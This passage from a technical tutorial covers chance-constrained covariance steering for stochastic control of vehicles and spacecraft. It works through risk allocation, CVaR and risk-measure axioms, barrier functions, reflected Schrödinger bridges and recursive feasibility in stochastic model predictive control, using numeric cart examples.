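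Suppose the wall is 2 m to the right of zero, and the cart may be beyond it after one second with a probability of at most 1%. Without control the probability is 7.9%. The designer can shift the mean to the left, reduce the spread, or do some of each:

| Plan | Final mean (m) | Final standard deviation (m) | Effort (m²/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the mean only | −1.29 | 1.41 | 1.66 |
| Reduce the spread only | 0 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
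| Best combination | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.35 |

The best plan shifts the mean from zero by 28 cm and reduces the standard deviation to 0.98 m. Either change alone would leave the probability of a violation above the limit.

Sometimes shifting the mean is not enough. Okamoto and colleagues simulate a vehicle that must stay between two lines that converge toward its goal, as an aircraft must on a landing approach. The vehicle starts about 10 units away and takes 20 steps, with a limit of 0.05% on the probability of crossing either line at any step. If the controller steers only the mean, the spread grows until no path satisfies the limits. If it also steers the covariance but ignores the lines, part of the distribution falls outside them. The full method reduces the sideways spread as the passage narrows.

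This example also shows that a chance constraint can override a target covariance. The required final covariance permits a sideways standard deviation of 0.22, but the lines at the goal leave room for only 0.06. Matching the required covariance exactly would have put the vehicle beyond each line in 19% of runs, so the problem has a solution only because Okamoto and colleagues treat that covariance as an upper bound.

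How easily a solver can handle the margin depends on which unknowns it uses. The semidefinite program from the previous section uses the covariance $\Sigma_k$, but the margin contains a square root that is concave in $\Sigma_k$, which makes the constraint nonconvex. The usual remedy is to replace the root with its tangent at a guessed variance. The tangent lies above the root, so the constraint remains safe, but the margin is slightly larger than necessary. With a guess of 0.25 m² and an actual variance of 0.16 m², the tangent gives a standard deviation of 0.41 m instead of 0.40 m. Repeating the computation with the new variance as the guess removes most of the excess.

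In the square-root method of Kumagai and Oguri, $\sqrt{a^{\mathsf T}SS^{\mathsf T}a}$ is the length of the vector $S^{\mathsf T}a$, which is convex in $S$, so only the covariance equation remains nonconvex. As a third option, Okamoto and colleagues let each command depend on the whole history of the run. After a change of variables, both the margin and the dynamics are convex, but the controller has many more gains.

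### Many limits at once

Limiting the probability of violation to 1% at each of 20 steps still allows a probability of up to 20% over the whole run. If every step reaches the limit, the total is 1% when the same runs fail every time and 20% when different runs fail at each step. The safety of a person standing behind the wall depends on the whole run, so Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, use a *joint chance constraint*, which limits to $\Delta$ the probability of violating any of $M$ boundaries at any of $N$ steps.

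Computing the joint probability exactly means integrating a Gaussian over a region with as many dimensions as the stacked states. Boole's inequality replaces the integral with a sum. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, however the events depend on each other. If $\delta_{k,j}$ is the permitted probability of crossing boundary $j$ at step $k$, the joint limit holds whenever

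$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\delta_{k,j} \le \Delta,$$

and each separate limit is a margin of the kind derived above.

The simplest choice is to give every term the same share, $\Delta/(NM)$. For the cart, with one wall and 20 steps, a total of 1% leaves 0.05% per step, which increases the margin at a variance of 0.25 m² from 1.16 m to 1.65 m. With 200 steps, the margin would be 1.95 m. Equal shares remain common. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) uses them but notes that a two-step method could optimize the shares.

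Part of the extra margin is unnecessary because Boole's inequality counts a run twice if the cart is beyond the wall at two steps, and a cart that is beyond the wall now will probably still be there a twentieth of a second later. Suppose feedback holds the variance of a cart's position at 0.25 m², the wall is 1.65 m away, and the position is checked every 0.05 seconds. The probabilities of a violation at each of 20 checks add up to 1%, but the chance that the cart is beyond the wall at one or more of them is at most about 0.6%. This double counting accounts for roughly 10 cm of the margin.

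Dividing the permitted risk equally among the time steps can waste far more. A vehicle that is far from any wall for most of its run has almost no chance of hitting one during those steps, so the risk allotted to them goes unused. At the few steps where a wall is close, the vehicle must then keep a wider margin than necessary.

An alternative to Boole's inequality is to draw many samples of the noise and give each one a yes-or-no variable for whether the plan is allowed to fail in that sample. At most a share $\Delta$ of the samples may fail, and a sample that violates several constraints counts as only one failure. But Küçükyavuz and Jiang report that the resulting problem is NP-hard for joint constraints, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. The approach also needs many samples when failures are rare.

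### Iterative risk allocation

A better division gives more of the permitted risk to the steps where it is useful. The shares $\delta_{k,j}$ cannot simply join the other unknowns, because the margin multiplies $\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta_{k,j})$ by a standard deviation that the gains also determine, and the product is not convex. Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams proposed a way round this in 2008. An inner problem finds the best controller for fixed shares, and an outer problem adjusts the shares. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras applied the scheme to covariance steering:

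1. Give every boundary and step the same share, $\Delta/(NM)$.
2. Solve the convex covariance steering problem with these shares.
3. From the resulting means and covariances, compute the risk $\bar\delta_{k,j}$ that the plan actually runs at each boundary and step. A constraint is *active* if this equals its share and *inactive* if it is smaller.
4. Move the share of each inactive constraint part of the way down to the actual risk, from $\delta$ to $\rho\delta + (1-\rho)\bar\delta$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1.
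5. Divide the risk this frees equally among the active constraints.
6. Solve again, and stop when the cost hardly changes or when all or none of the constraints are active.

Suppose the cart must respect a wall at four steps with a total risk of 1%, and the first solution comes near the wall only at the last two. With $\rho = 0.7$, the value Pilipovsky and Tsiotras start from, one round gives:

| Step | Initial share | Actual risk | New share |
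|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0.178% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.190% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.316% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.316% |

At a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the margin for the last two steps falls from 1.40 m to 1.37 m. If the actual risks at the first two steps stayed the same, further rounds would lower the shares for those steps towards their actual risks, and the margin for the last two steps would fall towards 1.30 m.

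The cost never rises from one round to the next. In step 4, the old plan still satisfies the tightened limits because the algorithm takes away only risk that the plan was not using. In step 5, the limits only become looser, so the old plan remains available and one with a lower cost may become available too. If $\Delta$ is at most 0.5 and the cost is convex, the outer problem is also convex. Each round requires solving one semidefinite program.

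Risk allocation makes use of unused shares of the allowed risk, but it does not correct for overlap between violations, which Boole's inequality counts twice. In a simulated spacecraft rendezvous with a 3% limit, Pilipovsky and Tsiotras report a total risk of 1.23% with equal shares and 2.998% with optimized shares. Because 2.998% is so close to the limit, it is probably the sum of the separate risks, in which case the true joint probability is lower.

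In that rendezvous, optimizing the shares more than doubled the risk and reduced the objective function only slightly. A designer who regards 3% as a limit, and would prefer less risk, might do better with equal shares. Optimizing the shares matters more when a passage is so tight that equal shares leave no solution, provided that the designer can find a feasible allocation to start from.

### Cone-shaped regions

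Some boundaries are curved. A docking camera has a cone-shaped field of view, so an approaching spacecraft must keep its sideways offset below a radius that shrinks as it gets closer. A designer can approximate the cone with many flat planes, but each plane adds a constraint at every time step.

Pilipovsky and Tsiotras instead treat the cross-section as a disc. Let the sideways offset have mean $\bar\xi$, and let $\sigma_{\max}$ be its standard deviation in the direction where it is largest. The offset stays within a radius $r$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

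$$\|\bar\xi\| + \sigma_{\max}\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)} \;\le\; r.$$

The proof encloses the elliptical contours of the distribution in circles, for which the probability has a simple formula. For a 1% probability of violation, the factor is 3.03, compared with 2.33 for a flat wall, because the offset can now exceed the limit in any direction.

They also fit a rectangle inside the disc, with a separate two-sided limit on each coordinate, and compare two ways of making those limits convex. In their tests, the disc formula gave the least conservative plans. One of the rectangle versions guarantees only that the violation probability is at most 1.25 times the stated limit, but a designer can compensate by setting a lower limit.

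A more serious problem affects all three. The radius $r$ is random because it depends on the distance to the docking port, but the method replaces $r$ with its mean. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras offer a proof that this is safe, but it relies on an inequality that does not hold in general. Suppose a spacecraft is on average 10 m from the tip of a cone with a half-angle of 15°, with a standard deviation of 1 m along the axis, and is exactly 2.5 m to the side. The mean radius is 2.68 m, so the spacecraft is certain to satisfy the averaged constraint. Yet it is outside the cone whenever it is less than about 9.3 m from the tip along the axis, which happens in a quarter of cases.

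The designer can fix this by splitting a 1% risk budget equally between the radius and the offset. In this example, the true radius exceeds 1.99 m with probability 99.5%, so the offset must stay within 1.99 m with the same probability. By Boole's inequality, the total risk is then at most 1%.

### Limits on the control

Feedback makes the command random too. If the state is Gaussian and the policy is linear, the command is also Gaussian, so it has some probability of exceeding any finite thrust limit. *Robust Spacecraft Low-Thrust Trajectory Design* therefore also formulates the thrust limit as a chance constraint.

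For a single motor, the speed limit is a pair of flat boundaries, one in each direction. Under the least-effort policy that reduces the variance of the cart's position from 1 m² to 0.25 m², the standard deviation of the commanded speed rises from 0.79 m/s at the start to 1.91 m/s at the end. To carry out 99% of the commands at every moment, the motor needs a top speed of 4.9 m/s, although 2.0 m/s would be enough at the start. A slower motor would need a policy that makes more of the correction early.

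With several thrusters the limit usually applies to the length of the thrust vector. Oguri (2024), in *Chance-Constrained Control for Safe Spacecraft Autonomy*, brings together convex forms of the costs and constraints that recur in spacecraft planning. For the thrust limit, it is enough that

$$\|v_k\| + \alpha\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(P_{u,k})} \;\le\; u_{\max},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(P_{u,k})$ is the largest variance of the command in any direction. The factor $\alpha$ is the radius that a standard Gaussian vector of the same dimension exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. This condition is safe but not tight. For one motor and a 1% limit, $\alpha$ is 2.58, even if the average command is so strongly positive that only the upper limit matters and 2.33 would do.

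In the remaining 1% of cases the motor saturates, the cart does not receive the planned correction, and its later distribution differs from the computed one. Okamoto and Tsiotras prevent this with a controller that enforces hard limits on the command. It clips each disturbance to a fixed range before feeding it back, so the command stays bounded however large the noise is. But the state is then no longer Gaussian, so the margin of 2.33 standard deviations is no longer proven to guarantee the 1% limit. The Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality, which holds for every distribution with the same mean and variance, requires a margin of 9.95 standard deviations for that limit. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras use the clipped controller but keep the Gaussian margins, and report that these worked well in their simulations, though this is evidence only for the example they simulated.

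### Obstacles

The free space around an obstacle is not convex. A car can pass a parked lorry on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths goes through the lorry. A single Gaussian distribution cannot sensibly cover both sides, so the planner has to choose a side.

The usual method covers the free space with overlapping convex sets and assigns one set to each time step. The overlaps give the vehicle room to pass from one set to the next. Okamoto and Tsiotras used this method in *Optimal Stochastic Vehicle Path Planning Using Covariance Steering* (2018), and *PRISM* (2026) similarly restricts the position to a sequence of safe polytopes, which are regions bounded by flat faces. Each face acts as a wall with its own margin.

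Once the sequence is fixed, the problem is no harder than before, but choosing the sequence is difficult because the number of possibilities grows quickly with the number of obstacles. The method is also conservative in a way that Boole's inequality is not, because it counts a vehicle as in violation when it leaves its assigned polytope, even if it has only entered the neighbouring one, which is also free of obstacles. *PRISM* limits the risk separately at each step, so a designer who wants a limit for the whole run still has to divide it among the steps.

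### Policies that need only the current state

The history-dependent policies that make chance constraints convex have a practical drawback. The command at step $k$ is

$$u_k = v_k + \sum_{i=0}^{k}K_{k,i}(x_i - \mu_i),$$

so the controller must store every past state and $N(N+1)/2$ gain matrices. It was unclear whether the constrained problem really needs this memory. After all, the cart's past positions do not affect where it goes next, given where it is now.

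*On the Optimality of Markovian Policies for Chance-Constrained Covariance Steering* (Kumagai and Oguri, 2026) proves that any optimal history-dependent policy can be converted into one that uses only the current state, $u_k = v_k + H_k(x_k - \mu_k)$, and issues the same commands with probability one. The states, cost and risks are therefore the same.

The theorem requires every constraint to be *covariance-monotonic*. If a constraint has the form $g(\mu, P) \le 0$, this means that

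$$P_1 \preceq P_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(\mu,P_1) \le g(\mu,P_2),$$

so that more spread can never make the constraint easier to satisfy. The margin rule for a flat wall meets this condition if $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.5, as do the thrust limit above and an upper bound on the final covariance. An exact covariance target does not, because reducing the spread can violate it.

The new gain is

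$$H_k = P_{ux,k}\,P_{x,k}^{\dagger},$$

where $P_{x,k}$ is the covariance of the current state and $P_{ux,k}$ the covariance between command and current state under the old policy. The dagger denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when there is one. With one state variable, $H_k$ is the slope of the regression line that predicts the command from the current position.

To see why this loses nothing, suppose the cart moves in steps, $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k$, with an initial variance and noise of 1 m² each. It does nothing in the first step, so $x_1$ has variance 2 m². In the second step a history-dependent policy commands $u_1 = -0.4x_1 - 0.2x_0$. The covariance of $u_1$ and $x_1$ is −1, so the regression slope is $H_1 = -0.5$. The part of the command that the current position does not predict is

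$$e_1 = u_1 + 0.5x_1 = 0.1x_1 - 0.2x_0,$$

with a variance of 0.02 m². This remainder is uncorrelated with $x_1$ and with all future noise, so it does the same harm as a random command. Dropping it reduces the control effort from 0.52 to 0.50 m² and the next variance from 1.52 to 1.50 m².

The general proof applies this argument backwards from the last step. Dropping the remainder leaves the means unchanged and cannot increase any covariance, so monotonic constraints still hold. Dropping a nonzero remainder would also lower the objective, because effort always has a positive weight. The original policy was optimal, so its remainder must have been zero. If the initial covariance and the noise covariances are all positive definite, meaning that there is some randomness in every direction, the gains on past states are zero in the optimal solution, and the designer can just read off the gains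 on the current state.

The controller now stores $N$ gain matrices instead of $N(N+1)/2$, and it no longer stores past states. This reduces the number of matrices from 210 to 20 for 20 steps, and from 32,896 to 256 for 256 steps. The conversion doesn't reduce the computation done beforehand, because it starts from the solution of the history-dependent problem. Kumagai and Oguri also prove a version of this result for controllers that use only a Kalman filter's estimate of the state.

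Designers often restrict the variables of the convex problem to a block-diagonal form to save time, as Pilipovsky and Tsiotras do, but the conversion can then fail. The solution is optimal only within the restricted class, so the proof does not apply. Kumagai and Oguri tested this on the narrowing-passage example of Okamoto and colleagues. Without the restriction, the original and converted policies agreed to within solver accuracy. With it, they differed by about 26% of the size of the feedback command, and tightening the solver's tolerance did not help. Kumagai and Oguri warn that the converted policy can violate the constraints under the restriction.

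The theorem compares only affine policies, which are linear apart from a constant term. Kumagai and Oguri say it is unknown whether these are the best of all policies for constrained problems. The cart example shows that they are not when the constraint is on the probability itself rather than on the mean and covariance. With the wall at 2 m and a 1% limit, the best affine policy needs an effort of 0.35 m²/s, while the Schrödinger bridge argument gives a nonlinear policy that needs only 0.12 m²/s. The nonlinear policy barely pushes the cart when it is far to the left of the wall and pushes mainly when it is close to the wall or beyond it. An affine policy also has to pull back carts that are far to the left and in no danger. The drawback of the nonlinear policy is that, near the wall, its commands grow without limit just before the deadline.

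## Severity, risk over a whole run and repeated planning

A chance constraint at each time step limits the probability that the cart is past the wall at that step. The cart can still hit the wall hard, touch it between two steps, or hit it on a later run. These problems need separate remedies, some of which are weaker than they look.

### How bad a violation is

Two controllers that each let the cart pass the wall in 1% of runs satisfy the same chance constraint, even if the cart overshoots by a centimetre under one and by a metre under the other. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for outcomes that vary in severity.

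Let $Z$ be the loss in a run. Its *value-at-risk* (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the smallest threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : \mathbb P(Z > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

The chance constraint $\mathbb P(Z>0)\le\alpha$ is the same as $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\le 0$. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) averages the loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

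$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\tau(Z)\,d\tau.$$

For a standard Gaussian, the 1% VaR is $z = 2.33$. The CVaR is the average beyond that point, $e^{-z^2/2}/(0.01\sqrt{2\pi}) = 2.67$. If the standard deviation of the cart's position is 0.5 m, a limit on the 1% CVaR requires a margin of 1.33 m, compared with 1.16 m for a limit on the VaR.

A chance constraint with a limit of about 0.4% would require the same margin. So for a Gaussian state and a loss proportional to distance, CVaR only tightens the limit, and the convex programs for covariance steering still apply. CVaR matters more when the tails are heavier or when damage grows faster than distance, for example with the square of the impact speed. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the 1% VaR is 2.62 standard deviations and the CVaR is 4.04.

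CVaR is harder to test than a probability of violation. In 1,000 runs, only the ten worst contribute to an estimate of the 1% CVaR, and a single extreme run can dominate it.

### Axioms for a robot's risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit a sum $\rho(Z)$ to cover the random cost $Z$ of repairs, accidents, fuel and so on. They assume that all costs are in money and propose six axioms for the deposit:

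| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $Z \le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z)\le\rho(Z')$ |
| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost $c$ raises the deposit by exactly $c$ |
| Positive homogeneity | Multiplying every cost by $\beta\ge0$ multiplies the deposit by $\beta$ |
| Subadditivity | $\rho(Z+Z')\le\rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$ |
| Comonotone additivity | If $Z$ and $Z'$ always rise and fall together, $\rho(Z+Z')=\rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$ |
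| Law invariance | Costs with the same distribution require the same deposit |

CVaR, the expected cost and the worst-case cost satisfy all six. VaR fails subadditivity. Suppose two robots each have an independent 0.8% chance of causing €1,000 of damage. The 1% VaR of each is zero, but the chance that at least one causes damage is 1.6%, so their joint VaR is €1,000. The CVaR of each is €800, and their joint CVaR is €1,006, which is less than the sum of the two.

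VaR also doesn't reflect how large the costs beyond its threshold are. In one of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, the first controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At the 30% level, the second controller has the lower VaR (1.99 versus 2), so choosing by VaR would select it.

The mean plus a multiple of the variance satisfies only two of the six axioms, translation invariance and law invariance, though it is convenient in covariance steering, where the mean and variance are already available. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller that costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability with one that costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is higher, at 3.75 against 3.44, because the variance also penalizes unusually good outcomes.

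Any risk measure that satisfies the first four axioms equals the worst expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For the 1% CVaR, that set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as the noise model does. A limit on CVaR therefore gives some protection against a wrong noise model, provided the model gives the dangerous outcomes a nonzero probability. Measures that satisfy all six axioms are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels.

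Majumdar and Pavone doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity suit low-level control. A humanoid robot might have one cost for tilting its torso and another for looking away from a target. It cannot do the two tasks separately, so adding a separate deposit for each has no clear meaning.

Putting a price on every outcome seems a bigger problem for safety. CVaR is translation invariant, so saving €10 of fuel on every run can offset a €10 increase in the CVaR of injury costs. A designer who rejects that trade should keep injuries out of the cost function and limit them separately.

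Positive homogeneity is debatable too. Majumdar and Pavone justify it as a change of units, but it means that a loss ten times as large needs only ten times the deposit, even if the larger loss would bankrupt the operator. The entropic risk measure, based on the average of an exponential of the cost, violates this axiom and gives large losses more than proportional weight.

### Contact between time steps

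Suppose the uncontrolled cart starts at exactly zero, and the wall is 2 m to the right. The probability that the cart is past the wall after one second is 2.3%. The probability that it touches the wall at some time during that second is exactly twice that, 4.6%.

This follows from the *reflection principle* for Brownian motion. Consider the moment when the cart first reaches the wall's position. From then on, the noise is as likely to carry it right as left, so half of the runs that touch the wall end beyond it. Every run that ends beyond the wall must have touched it on the way, because the path is continuous. Hence

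$$\mathbb P\Big(\max_{0\le t\le1}x(t)\ge b\Big) = 2\,\mathbb P\big(x(1)\ge b\big).$$

Checking the cart's position at 20 evenly spaced moments would find it past the wall in about 3.3% of runs and miss the other contacts. More frequent checks miss fewer contacts, but they make the bound from Boole's inequality useless. That bound is the sum of the probabilities at each check, which is about 13% for 20 checks and more than 100% for 200, while the true probability never exceeds 4.6%.

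The factor of two depends on the cart being equally likely to end on either side of the wall after touching it. A controller that pulls the cart back towards zero makes it less likely to end beyond the wall, so the probability of contact is more than twice the probability of ending there. Narrowing the final distribution can make this ratio arbitrarily large, so a small probability of ending beyond the wall is poor evidence that the run was safe.

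If the motor holds a constant speed between checks, an exact correction is available. When the cart is at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the wall at two checks $h$ seconds apart, the probability that it touched the wall in between is

$$e^{-2d_1d_2/h}.$$

With checks every 0.05 seconds, this probability is 20% if the cart is 20 cm from the wall at two consecutive checks, but about one in 20,000 if it is 50 cm away at both. The formula doesn't include the motor's speed because the two observed positions already reflect it.

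### Barrier functions

For most systems, the probability of leaving the permitted region before a deadline has no simple formula. It satisfies a partial differential equation, which takes a lot of computation to solve on a grid when there are many state variables. A *stochastic barrier function* gives an upper bound on the probability without solving that equation.

The designer looks for a function $B$ that is never negative in the permitted region and at least 1 on its boundary. For the cart, the average of $B$ grows from position $x$ at the rate

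$$\mathcal L B = \frac{\partial B}{\partial t} + u\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial x} + \frac12\frac{\partial^2B}{\partial x^2}.$$

Suppose this rate is at most $c \ge 0$ throughout the region, and stop each run at first contact or at time $T$, whichever comes first. The average of $B$ at that moment is at most $B(x_0, 0) + cT$. Runs that touched the boundary contribute at least 1 to the average and the others at least 0, so

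$$\mathbb P(\text{exit before } T) \le B(x_0,0) + cT.$$

For the uncontrolled cart with its wall at 2 m, the function $B = x^2/4$ grows by an average of ¼ per second and gives a bound of 25%. The function $B = e^{2x-2-2t}$ has zero average growth and gives a bound of 13.5%, which is closer to the true 4.6% but still about three times too high. Finding a good function is much of the difficulty, and semidefinite programs can search for polynomial ones.

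The growth rate depends on the control, so a designer can choose commands that keep it small. If the cart drives left at a steady 1 m/s, $B = e^{2x-4}$ has zero growth and does not depend on time. The probability of *ever* touching the wall is then at most 1.8%, but this bound relies on the cart driving left forever. No such permanent guarantee exists in a bounded region, because unbounded noise eventually drives the state out.

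### Reflecting the system at the wall

A different approach builds the wall into the reference process. Caluya and Halder (2020), in *Reflected Schrödinger Bridge*, add a term to the dynamics that acts only at the boundary and pushes the state back inside:

$$dx = \big(f(t,x) + u\big)\,dt + \sqrt{2\theta}\,dw + n(x)\,d\gamma.$$

Here $f$ is the motion without control or noise, $\theta$ sets the noise strength, and $n$ points straight inwards from the boundary. The process $\gamma$ increases only while the state is at the boundary, by just enough to keep it from leaving, so every path stays in the region. The controller reaches the target distribution with the least effort.

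The Schrödinger system has the same form, with added boundary conditions. For a cart between two walls with $f = 0$, the slopes of $\varphi$ and $\hat\varphi$ must both be zero at the walls. The control is proportional to the slope of $\log\varphi$, so it is also zero there. But with an infinite state cost beyond the wall, the control grew without limit as the cart approached it.

Caluya and Halder steer a cart of this kind, confined between walls at −4 and 4, from a distribution with one peak to one with two. A cosine series gives the uncontrolled cart's transition probabilities. These are positive everywhere, so the alternating iteration for the two functions converges. All 100 simulated paths stay between the walls. Caluya and Halder also solve an example in a square, with a drift derived from a potential.

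The guarantee depends on the mechanism that supplies the reflection. The objective does not penalize the push $d\gamma$, and no motor with a limited speed could produce it. An uncontrolled cart that starts at a reflecting wall needs a total push of 0.8 m on average over the first second, all of it delivered during contact. If the wall itself delivers the push, the reflection is a collision, so the method suits particles in a container or robots with soft bumpers better than a car near a person. A designer can place the reflecting boundary short of the real wall, as Caluya and Halder suggest, but a real motor may still overshoot that boundary.

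Reflection is harder for systems that cannot move in every direction. A car at a kerb cannot jump sideways. Adu (2026), in *Reflected Schrödinger Bridge Problem over Noncharacteristic Sub-Riemannian Manifolds*, therefore reflects the system along the available direction that points most strongly inwards. If the columns of $g(x)$ are the directions in which the controls and the noise act, this direction is

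$$r = \frac{g\,g^{\mathsf T}n}{\|g^{\mathsf T}n\|}.$$

Adu proves that a unique bridge exists under several conditions, one of which is that $g^{\mathsf T}n$ is never zero on the boundary. This excludes some ordinary cases. For example, a simple car model can only drive along its heading and turn. When the car is parallel to a wall, neither motion moves it away from the wall at that instant, so $g^{\mathsf T}n = 0$ and the theory does not apply.

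### Many runs

If each run has a 1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent runs is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Dependence between runs can lower this chance, but the average stays at one violation per 100 runs. For example, if a bad sensor causes the violations, they may all happen on the same day.

A designer who wants at most a 1% risk over 100 runs must limit each run to about 0.01%. For a cart that makes one run per second, keeping the risk to 1% over an eight-hour shift means limiting each run to about one in three million. At a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the Gaussian margin is then 2.48 m, compared with 1.16 m for a 1% limit on each run, if the noise model holds that far into the tail.

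### Replanning and recursive feasibility

So far the controller has computed one policy and followed it to the end. In *model predictive control*, it instead measures the state at each step, plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and carries out only the first command before planning again. The stochastic version includes chance constraints in every plan. The method keeps working only if each new planning problem has a solution, a property called *recursive feasibility*.

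Suppose the cart moves in steps, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.3 m per step and a motor that can move it at most 0.5 m per step. The wall is at 2 m, and the probability that the cart is past it at the next step must be at most 1%. The planned next position can therefore be at most 1.30 m, so no plan exists if the cart is beyond 1.80 m. When the planner aims for 1.30 m, the noise carries the cart past 1.80 m in 4.8% of cases. In most of these the cart has not reached the wall, but the solver reports the problem as infeasible and returns no command.

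Okamoto and Tsiotras (2019), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Systems Using Optimal Covariance Steering*, prevent this by constraining the end of each plan. The final covariance must be no larger than a matrix $\Sigma_f$ that some feedback gain $\tilde K$ can hold indefinitely:

$$\Sigma_f = (A+B\tilde K)\,\Sigma_f\,(A+B\tilde K)^{\mathsf T} + DD^{\mathsf T}.$$

The final mean must lie in a set that the mean never leaves under the same gain. All the margins must hold throughout this set when the covariance is $\Sigma_f$.

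The controller can then always form a new plan by dropping the first step of the old one, keeping the rest, and appending one step with the gain $\tilde K$. The mean stays in its set, and the covariance stays below $\Sigma_f$ because a smaller covariance before the extra step gives a smaller one after it. In the cart example, a gain of −0.5 holds the variance at 0.12 m², so any plan that ends with a variance of at most 0.12 m² can be extended one step at a time indefinitely.

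The argument holds only if the new plan starts from the mean and covariance that the old plan predicted. The controller first tries to plan from the measured state, and if that problem has no solution, it plans from the prediction instead.

Okamoto and Tsiotras also simulate a racing car at 15 m/s that must stay within 2 m of the centreline. An earlier method took the final covariance from a standard regulator, which gave a sideways standard deviation of 5.2 m, far too wide for the road. Choosing $\Sigma_f$ directly reduces it to 0.60 m. Keeping the probability of being over an edge to one in a thousand then requires a margin of 1.86 m, which just fits within the 2 m. All 100 simulated runs stayed on the road. But the limit applies separately to each half-second step. If the car had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being over one edge at every step for an hour, it would be over that edge at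 about seven of the 7,200 steps.

*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Knaup and Tsiotras, 2024) extends the guarantee to systems whose matrices change over time within known bounds. The final conditions must then hold for every matrix within those bounds. *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems* (2024) obtains recursive feasibility for nonlinear systems, however large the noise is.

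### When the measured state has no safe plan

A controller that falls back on a prediction can formally meet its constraint while ignoring a measurement that shows danger. Suppose the plan predicted that the cart would be at 1.30 m, but it is really at 1.95 m. If the fallback plan commands a move of 15 cm to the left, the cart has a 25% chance of being past the wall at the next step. Moving the motor's full 50 cm to the left would reduce this to 3.3%.

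Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, compare this to driving on after a puncture because a flat tyre was unlikely when the journey began. That probability was correct at the start but no longer applies once the tyre is flat. They also point out that these schemes are inconsistent, because they reject a state as infeasible at the first step but accept the same state later by planning from a fictitious one. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) continues the practice, with chance constraints that hold conditionally on the last measured state from which a plan existed.

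Fiacchini and colleagues always plan from the measured state and relax the constraints when necessary. They multiply the permitted sets of states and commands by factors $\gamma_x,\gamma_u\ge1$ and add a penalty proportional to the larger of $\gamma_x-1$ and $\gamma_u-1$ to keep the relaxation as small as possible. The problem stays convex, and they prove that the need for relaxation vanishes over time in expectation.

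In 1,000 simulated runs of ten steps, they compared their method with one that applies its constraints to predicted states. Well inside the feasible region, the average costs were almost equal, at 2,951 and 2,956. Near its edge, planning from the measured state reduced the average cost from 11,085 to 8,584.

A harder test started outside the feasible region. With no limit on the first command, every run satisfied the state limits from the next step on, but the first command always exceeded the input limit. With a hard limit on the first command, every run violated the state limits for four steps. The second result applies to a motor already at full power. Relaxation shows that the original guarantee no longer holds, but it does not make such a state safe. Fiacchini and colleagues convert the relaxation into a new estimate of the probability of staying within the original limits, which a supervisor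 could use to trigger an emergency stop.

### Risk measures under replanning

Replanning can also change decisions based on CVaR. Suppose a designer accepts a task only if its CVaR, here the average cost over the worst two thirds of outcomes, is at most zero. A coin toss sends the robot down one of two corridors. The first always costs 0. The second costs 20 with probability one third and otherwise saves 20. Before the toss, the CVaR is 5, so the designer rejects the task, even though the CVaR will be zero and the task acceptable once the robot knows its corridor, whichever one it is.

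Majumdar and Pavone call a risk measure *time-consistent* if such reversals cannot happen. They recommend compounding one-step measures, starting from the last step. For costs $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ at two successive steps, the risk at the start is

$$\rho_0\big(Z_1 + \rho_1(Z_2)\big),$$

where $\rho_1$ assesses the second cost after the first step. In the corridor example, both corridors have a risk of zero after the toss, so the compounded risk before it is zero too.

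They acknowledge that the compounded number is harder to interpret. It can also be extremely conservative. For the uncontrolled cart starting at zero, the 1% CVaR of its displacement after one second is 2.67 m. Compounding the 1% CVaR gives 11.9 m if that second is divided into 20 steps and 37.7 m if it is divided into 200, although the cart's motion is the same. The designer would have to choose a milder risk level for each step and change it whenever the step length changes.

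## Nonlinear dynamics and distributions that are not Gaussian

Most of the results above assume linear dynamics and a Gaussian state. Steering, air drag and gravity are nonlinear, and the position of a vehicle that may pass an obstacle on either side has a distribution with two peaks. Four families of methods handle such cases, but each loses some of the guarantees of the linear theory.

### How curved dynamics deform a Gaussian

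A linear system stretches and rotates a distribution the same way everywhere, so the elliptical contours of a Gaussian remain ellipses. In a nonlinear system, the stretching depends on the state.

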